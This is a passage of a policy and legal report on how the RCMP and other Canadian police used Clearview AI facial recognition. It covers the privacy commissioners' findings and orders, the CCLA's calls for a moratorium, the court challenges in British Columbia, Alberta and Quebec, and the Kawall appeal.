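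Two years later the RCMP gave a much smaller number. Chief Superintendent Gordon Sage, whose branch includes the child exploitation centre, told the ethics committee on 9 May 2022 that the force had used facial recognition on "only three occasions", according to the House of Commons transcript. Two were child exploitation cases. In one of them, police identified a victim whom investigators around the world had sought for nine or ten years. The third was the pursuit of a fugitive abroad. He said many of the other searches were tests.

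Some of the difference could again come from how uses were counted, since the 14 uses to locate a suspect may all have concerned the one fugitive. The two child exploitation cases are harder to reconcile with the 19 victim identification uses, or with the 15 cases in the RCMP's February 2020 news release. Sage may have counted only successful searches, but he told the committee that there were no other cases.

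The RCMP's description of the tests also changed. In 2020 it said officers had tested Clearview on themselves, on other people who consented and on objects. Sage said officers had also searched for celebrities, who presumably had not consented. If tests explain most of the 521 searches, most of the RCMP's use of Clearview was unrelated to any crime.

The CCLA cited the gap between 78 and 521 as part of a "pattern of obfuscation". The changing numbers partly support this claim, but poor record-keeping would also produce them. The RCMP had no system for tracking new investigative tools and did not require officers to log searches outside investigations. Before the RCMP's false denial to the OPC in January 2020, its privacy staff had consulted internal experts who did not know about the accounts.

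In its other, stronger complaint, the association accused the RCMP of "doubling down" on an interpretation of a law written long before facial recognition, and argued that police must not choose surveillance tools based on "internal, behind-the-scenes interpretations of the law". At the May 2022 hearing, Roch Séguin, an RCMP director, said that the force's only legal opinion on using facial recognition came from the Department of Justice and was internal to the RCMP. The public could see the RCMP's conclusion about section 4 only as the OPC reported it.

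### What became of the RCMP's promises

The OPC classed the complaint as "well-founded and conditionally resolved", meaning that it had found a breach of the Privacy Act and that the RCMP had agreed to its recommendations but had not yet carried them out. The RCMP accepted every recommendation but rejected the finding behind them, and in May 2022 Sage confirmed that the force still disagreed. Another RCMP witness, quoted on openparliament.ca, said more softly that the force did not agree with the "full findings".

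The RCMP had 12 months to train the people who decide what personal information to collect, and to set up a system to track new kinds of collection. It also had to flag any that needed a legal assessment, finish each assessment before collection began, and monitor for unauthorised use. Carney (2021) reported in *RCMP Fails to Explain How It Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition* that Therrien confirmed to reporters that the commitments were unenforceable and that the penalty for breaking them would be damage to the force's reputation. Government policy already required privacy assessments when the RCMP began using Clearview, but the force had not done one.

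A new unit, the National Technology Onboarding Program (NTOP), did much of the work. It reviews investigative tools before officers use them. Sage's testimony shows why the RCMP needed such a unit. An investigator had bought the Clearview licences without the branch's director general knowing, and at the time officers could obtain licences "as they saw fit". The purchase did go through some internal approval. Carney obtained the request form, which included a warning that if superiors refused, "Children will continue to be abused and exploited online." Sage made a similar argument against the new process in 2022, telling the committee that victims were at risk while he waited for NTOP to assess facial recognition.

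The RCMP had expected the program to be operating by the fall of 2021, but it was still incomplete in May 2022, when Séguin said that its main parts would be ready by the June deadline. Séguin also said that some training might be late and that recruitment was difficult. The RCMP's own *Audit of Emerging Investigative Technologies* (2023) found that NTOP was not fully funded and had no established framework, policy or procedures at the time of the audit. Consulting NTOP had also been optional until May 2022, when the RCMP's commissioner told commanding officers that anyone considering a new operational technology needed to consult it.

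The auditors left out facial recognition because of ongoing legal proceedings, but they found similar problems with investigative genetic genealogy, in which police compare an unknown person's DNA with profiles in commercial ancestry databases. RCMP investigators had mostly bought this service on government payment cards, without formal contracts, and the force could not confirm how often they had used it or for what purposes.

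By March 2023 the OPC was satisfied that the RCMP had set up the structures and training it had promised. But NTOP's review of another product, Babel X, the following month suggested that they were not working well. Babel X gives police access to social media, the dark web and databases from dozens of other companies, some of which hold phone location data. NTOP approved it provisionally. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation of the RCMP’s collection of open-source information under Project Wide Awake* (2024) found that the RCMP had assessed these companies mainly by comparing their privacy policies with a checklist. The RCMP had identified no risks for any of them, including one that warned in its licence agreement that some of its content might be illegal for customers to possess.

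The dispute over section 4 then resumed. In 2021 the RCMP had promised "fulsome privacy assessments of third party data collection practices". It now said that this had meant checking only its own compliance with section 4, not whether suppliers obeyed the laws that applied to them. That reading is hard to reconcile with the wording of the promise. The OPC replied that the promise referred to "Canadian privacy legislation" and that the Clearview case had been entirely about an unlawful supplier.

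The RCMP also argued that it had no authority to investigate the confidential contracts between Babel Street, the company behind Babel X, and its data providers. The OPC said it wanted only enough information to give "a reasonable level of assurance", not a forensic audit. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets privacy policy for federal institutions, also brought guidance into effect in August 2023 under which institutions should take care that outside data providers have obtained personal information legally. Both points answer much of the complaint that the duty is unreasonable, but guidance does not settle what section 4 means. The RCMP continued to use Babel X, and this time the OPC recorded the complaint as "not resolved".

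The RCMP has since become somewhat more open about its tools. In September 2024 it published a "Transparency Blueprint" (RCMP, 2024) describing NTOP and three technologies, including drones and devices that imitate cell towers. CP24's *RCMP lifts veil on use of emerging technologies to fight crime* (2024) reported that the force planned to use face matching to sort images it had lawfully obtained as evidence, and expected to use facial recognition to identify suspects and victims in future.

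The RCMP's *2024-2025 Annual Report to Parliament on the Administration of the Privacy Act* (2025) shows that the force was still consulting on a draft facial recognition policy in March 2025, nearly four years after the OPC's finding. Its privacy staff reviewed 18 questionnaires for NTOP in the reporting year. The RCMP now says that one of the staff's contributions is to prevent risky projects like its use of Clearview.

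## What legal limits did McPhail and the CCLA seek, and what followed?

The CCLA first asked Toronto police to stop using facial recognition in May 2019, five months before an officer there tried Clearview. By March 2022, McPhail was asking Parliament to ban some uses and pause the rest. A parliamentary committee took up much of her proposal, but the government did not impose the pause. The limits that now bind Clearview in Canada come from provincial privacy commissioners, and the company is still challenging them in court.

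### How the demands developed

The 2019 demand concerned Toronto's mugshot system, which Chief Saunders had just reported on to the police board. In a submission by Michael Bryant, then its executive director, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association asked the board for a moratorium and wanted city council to vote on whether police should use facial recognition. If council said yes, privacy commissioners and outside experts would draft standards for a second vote. Police would need a warrant or, failing that, would have to justify each use to an independent body. Defendants would get affordable access to the facial recognition data.

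Bryant compared the technology to taking fingerprints and DNA from everyone at a busy downtown intersection. The comparison would be fair for live cameras scanning a crowd, but not for Toronto's searches of arrest photographs. His complaint about process was stronger, because police had been running searches for more than a year without a vote by city council or any legislature.

On 8 July 2020, two days after the RCMP lost access to Clearview, the CCLA co-signed a letter from the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group to Bill Blair, the federal public safety minister. According to the CCLA, the letter called for a ban on facial recognition surveillance by federal police and intelligence agencies, a meaningful public consultation, and clear laws and policies on the technology's use.

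McPhail's position before the ethics committee in March 2022 was more precise. She wanted a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance. For "more targeted uses", McPhail asked for a moratorium, particularly on policing, until Canada had "comprehensive and effective legislation" that:

1. provides a clear legal framework for using the technology;
2. includes rigorous accountability and transparency provisions;
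3. requires independent oversight;
4. creates effective means of enforcement when someone fails to comply.

These four conditions cover how a law should control police, but not which searches it should allow. Parliament could meet all four and still let officers search a database of scraped images with a judge's approval. McPhail left that choice to what "Canadians ultimately deem appropriate". She also asked for a single data protection law, grounded in human rights, to cover both companies and public bodies. That proposal addresses the gap Therrien had described between the two sets of laws.

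### Pause first, or regulate?

The obvious drawback of a moratorium is that police can't carry out some investigations while it lasts. Child exploitation cases are the most serious example, but McPhail's moratorium would also have covered mugshot systems. Toronto's figures for its own system imply that about 1,240 searches had led police to identify an offender by the end of May 2019. Police would have caught some of those offenders without the system, but probably not all.

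The downside of a moratorium also depends on how long legislators take. One that began in March 2022 and ended only when Parliament met McPhail's conditions would probably still be in force. But it would also have given police and ministers a reason to get a law passed. Without a moratorium, police can keep using their existing systems while they wait.

Canada's privacy commissioners took a different approach in their guidance for police, published as a draft in June 2021 and finalised in May 2022. The guidance lets a force use facial recognition if the force first identifies its legal authority and can show the use is necessary and proportionate. The force should also complete a privacy impact assessment, test for accuracy and bias, limit how long it keeps data, and tell the public what it is doing. A force that followed this guidance could not have adopted Clearview the way Toronto did.

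Unlike a statute, the guidance cannot create new offences or penalties. The commissioners recognised this and also asked legislators for a law that would define permitted uses, prohibit others and provide independent oversight. They and McPhail therefore wanted fairly similar laws, and differed mainly on what police should do before one existed. McPhail also saw some value in the guidance. A November 2021 CCLA post under her byline, about the association's submissions on the draft, said the guidance could help.

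### The committee's version of a moratorium

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics held nine meetings, heard 33 witnesses and issued its report, *Facial Recognition Technology and the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence*, in October 2022. The committee recommended a federal moratorium, which it said most witnesses supported. It also criticised RCMP officials as "very reluctant to provide complete answers".

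Several of the committee's 19 recommendations correspond to McPhail's conditions. The committee wanted legislation to define acceptable uses and prohibit others, including mass surveillance. It also wanted clear penalties for police violations and an oversight system with powers to audit and make orders. Federal institutions would have to disclose when they acquired facial recognition, even on a free trial, unless national security was at stake. Under that rule, the RCMP would have had to disclose its trial accounts as well as its paid ones.

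The committee went further than McPhail's four conditions by recommending amendments to both the Privacy Act and PIPEDA to prohibit capturing images of Canadians from the internet or public spaces to fill facial recognition databases. It also backed Therrien's call for an explicit duty to check suppliers, which it wanted in section 4 of the Privacy Act.

The recommended moratorium was weaker than the one McPhail sought. It would have applied to federal police and Canadian industries "unless implemented in confirmed consultation" with the OPC or through judicial authorization. Read literally, the RCMP could have gone ahead over the OPC's objections as long as it had consulted the OPC first. The moratorium also would not have covered Toronto police or neighbouring forces, which are not federal.

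The committee asked for a formal government response. The main privacy bill then before Parliament was C-27, which the government introduced in June 2022, four months before the report. The bill would have let the federal privacy commissioner issue binding orders under private-sector privacy law, a power the commissioner lacked during the Clearview investigation. But it would not have given the commissioner that power over the RCMP, which falls under the Privacy Act.

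In June 2023 the CCLA joined the Right2YourFace coalition in demanding action on facial recognition. That November the coalition called the government's bill "dangerous", and in April 2024 the CCLA joined a call to withdraw the bill's artificial intelligence provisions. McPhail had left her CCLA post by then. The whole bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

As of late 2026, no federal statute appears to specifically govern police facial recognition or prohibit scraped-image databases. Section 4 had not been amended when the RCMP and the OPC argued over it again in the Babel X case. The Law Commission of Ontario's *LCO Vancouver Roundtable Report* (2025) still described police use as a "law reform issue" and noted "considerable and growing interest" in the technology among governments and police.

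### The provincial orders

The commissioners of British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec already had the power to issue binding orders, which their federal counterpart lacked. In December 2021 they issued such orders against Clearview, based on their joint findings. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association welcomed the orders in a post under McPhail's byline.

British Columbia's order bars Clearview from offering clients in the province a service that uses British Columbians' faces collected without consent. It also requires Clearview to make "best efforts" to stop collecting, using and disclosing those faces and to delete the ones it already has. The commissioner chose this wording after learning that Clearview had agreed, in an Illinois lawsuit, to take steps to stop collecting Illinois residents' faces and to block searches of those it held. Clearview told him that it could not do the same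 for British Columbia, but did not say why.

Clearview challenged the order and lost in the province's Supreme Court in December 2024. The Court of Appeal also ruled against it unanimously on 18 February 2026 in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*, with reasons by Justice Iyer (2026).

#### Why British Columbia's law reaches an American company

A Canadian province can regulate an outside company only if the company has a "real and substantial connection" to the province. This was easy to show for Clearview until July 2020, because it was marketing its service to organisations in British Columbia. After Clearview left, the regulator could still make orders about what the company had done there.

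The harder question was whether the law still applied after Clearview left. The company argued that it no longer had users in the province and that nobody had shown the servers involved were there. It relied on a 2004 Supreme Court of Canada decision about music downloads, which treated the locations of servers, users and content providers as relevant. Iyer thought those locations mattered less now that companies collect information from the whole internet. She also drew on an earlier case in which the same court held that Google's crawler gathers information "in British Columbia" even though Google had no servers or offices there.

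Clearview called its collection of British Columbians' faces incidental because its crawler collects images regardless of where people are. Iyer reached the opposite conclusion, reasoning that access to the province was essential to Clearview because its business depends on collecting faces worldwide and it said it could not exclude British Columbia.

This reason is less convincing than Iyer's other one. Clearview's database had grown from three billion images to 30 billion by 2023, and would presumably work almost as well without one province's share. Iyer's other reason is that if Clearview were right, any company that collected personal information indiscriminately from around the world could escape local privacy law, because the more places it took data from, the less it would depend on any one of them.

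Clearview warned that the law would now apply to any company whose crawler picked up one photograph of one British Columbian. Iyer answered that this case involved systematic collection for commercial use, not an "incidental touching" of someone's data. She did not say how much collection would bring a company under the law, which leaves the exact limit unclear for smaller companies. The law firm BLG's *Beyond BC* (2026) describes the ruling as upholding the "broad reach" of provincial privacy laws.

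#### Two courts on "publicly available"

Clearview also repeated its argument that social media pages are publications. Iyer accepted that anything added to the exception's list of magazines, books and newspapers must be of the same kind. Magazine and newspaper authors create most of the content in those publications, while users create most of what is on social media. Another part of the regulation covers telephone and business directories, but only if people can refuse to be listed, which also suggests a narrow exception.

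On this point, the court asked only whether the commissioner's interpretation was reasonable, not whether it was the best one. It did not decide whether a narrow exception violates freedom of expression. It held that the Charter can help interpret a provision only when it is ambiguous, and agreed with the lower court that the commissioner had not considered this provision ambiguous.

Alberta's Court of King's Bench did decide the free-expression question. In May 2025 Justice Colin Feasby held that Alberta's narrow exception unjustifiably limited expression, because the consent requirement would also apply to ordinary search engines, which index personal information without asking each person. He struck out the words that tied "publication" to magazines, books and newspapers, leaving a broader exception for material someone has intentionally made public. Clearview still lost its challenge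 to the order, because a company also needs a reasonable purpose and Feasby upheld the commissioner's finding that Clearview did not have one.

Feasby's concern about search engines is serious. Requiring consent for every indexed photo would make much of the searchable web unlawful, which few of Clearview's critics want. But a search engine that finds pages containing a name is quite different from software that measures a stranger's face to identify them. The purpose test lets courts treat the two differently, and it survived in both provinces, so it is a safer basis for limiting scraped-image databases than the definition of a publication.

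#### Quebec and the Supreme Court of Canada

The Quebec challenge has moved more slowly. The Court of Quebec partly granted Clearview's request for confidentiality and sealing in March 2025, but had not published a decision on the order itself by 2 April 2026, according to Davidson and Ariganello's *Scraping The Surface* (2026).

Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada on 20 April 2026 for permission to appeal the British Columbia ruling. The court's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) shows that the commissioner and the province's attorney general responded in May and that Clearview replied on 1 June. The docket listed no decision as of 4 June, and no later decision has been found.

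Clearview argued that privacy law balances two competing rights, the individual's and the company's. Iyer rejected this, relying partly on a Federal Court of Appeal decision against Facebook that described the balance as between a person's right and a company's need. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear an appeal in that case. If it gives companies' interests more weight, Clearview's reading of the exceptions would become easier to defend.

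### What police use now, and the Kawall appeal

Toronto-area police are publicly known to have bought facial recognition systems from NEC and Idemia since 2018, and these search mugshots rather than scraped images. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association's March 2026 *CCLA Intervenes in Kawall on Police Use of Intrusive Facial Recognition Technologies* acknowledges that Ontario forces use facial recognition in a more limited way that "does not currently allow for identification of any person in Canada".

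Mugshot searches don't rely on an unlawful supplier, but their own legality is unsettled. Biometric Update's *Ontario privacy commissioner addresses police facial recognition mugshot programs* quotes a warning in the commissioner's guidance that the lawfulness of these searches, including under the Charter, was still an open question when the guidance came out.

An Ontario appeal, *R. v. Kawall*, concerns how police get the probe image. Police photographed Keenan Kawall during a face-to-face encounter in a parking lot. The CCLA says they had no grounds to suspect him of an offence and wanted to compile identifying information. About three weeks later, a low-quality video captured an assault by two people. Police identified one as a Mr. Siddiqui. They connected the other with the man in their photograph because the height and hair were similar and the suspect was seen with Siddiqui.

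They then ran the photograph through facial recognition, which returned 193 candidates. Someone compared the pictures by eye and picked Kawall. Police later obtained a warrant to search his address for clothes like the suspect's. The Ontario Court of Justice's *R v Siddiqui* lists charges against both men, including robbery and aggravated assault, and a further charge of attempted murder against Kawall.

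At trial, Kawall argued that the photograph violated section 8 of the Charter, which protects against unreasonable search. The judge agreed that the officer had broken Ontario's carding regulation, which restricts when police may collect identifying information without informed consent. But the judge held that Kawall had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the photograph because he was in a public place where other cameras were recording him. The judge added that the officer had not taken the picture with facial recognition in mind.

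The CCLA answers with its "technological carding" argument. Even if the officer planned no search, the force could still run one later, and that matters more to the person photographed than what the officer planned. A bystander may record the same face but can't normally search for it in a police database.

In *R. v. Kawall*, Associate Chief Justice Fairburn (2026) allowed the CCLA to intervene on 27 February 2026. It could argue that the availability of facial recognition affects how much privacy people can expect in public, and that using the technology on an unlawfully taken photograph violates section 8. It could not argue that facial recognition worsens discrimination in policing, a claim central to McPhail's case before Parliament. The trial record contained no evidence on that question, and Kawall had declined to pursue racial bias when the trial judge raised it.

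Fairburn also noted that neither side had challenged the constitutionality of facial recognition, and that the record was too limited for conclusive findings about it. Even a complete win for Kawall would therefore be unlikely to stop police from searching mugshots with lawfully obtained images, but it could make it harder for police to photograph people without grounds and identify them later. The CCLA presented its argument to the Court of Appeal in March 2026, but no judgment on the appeal has been found.
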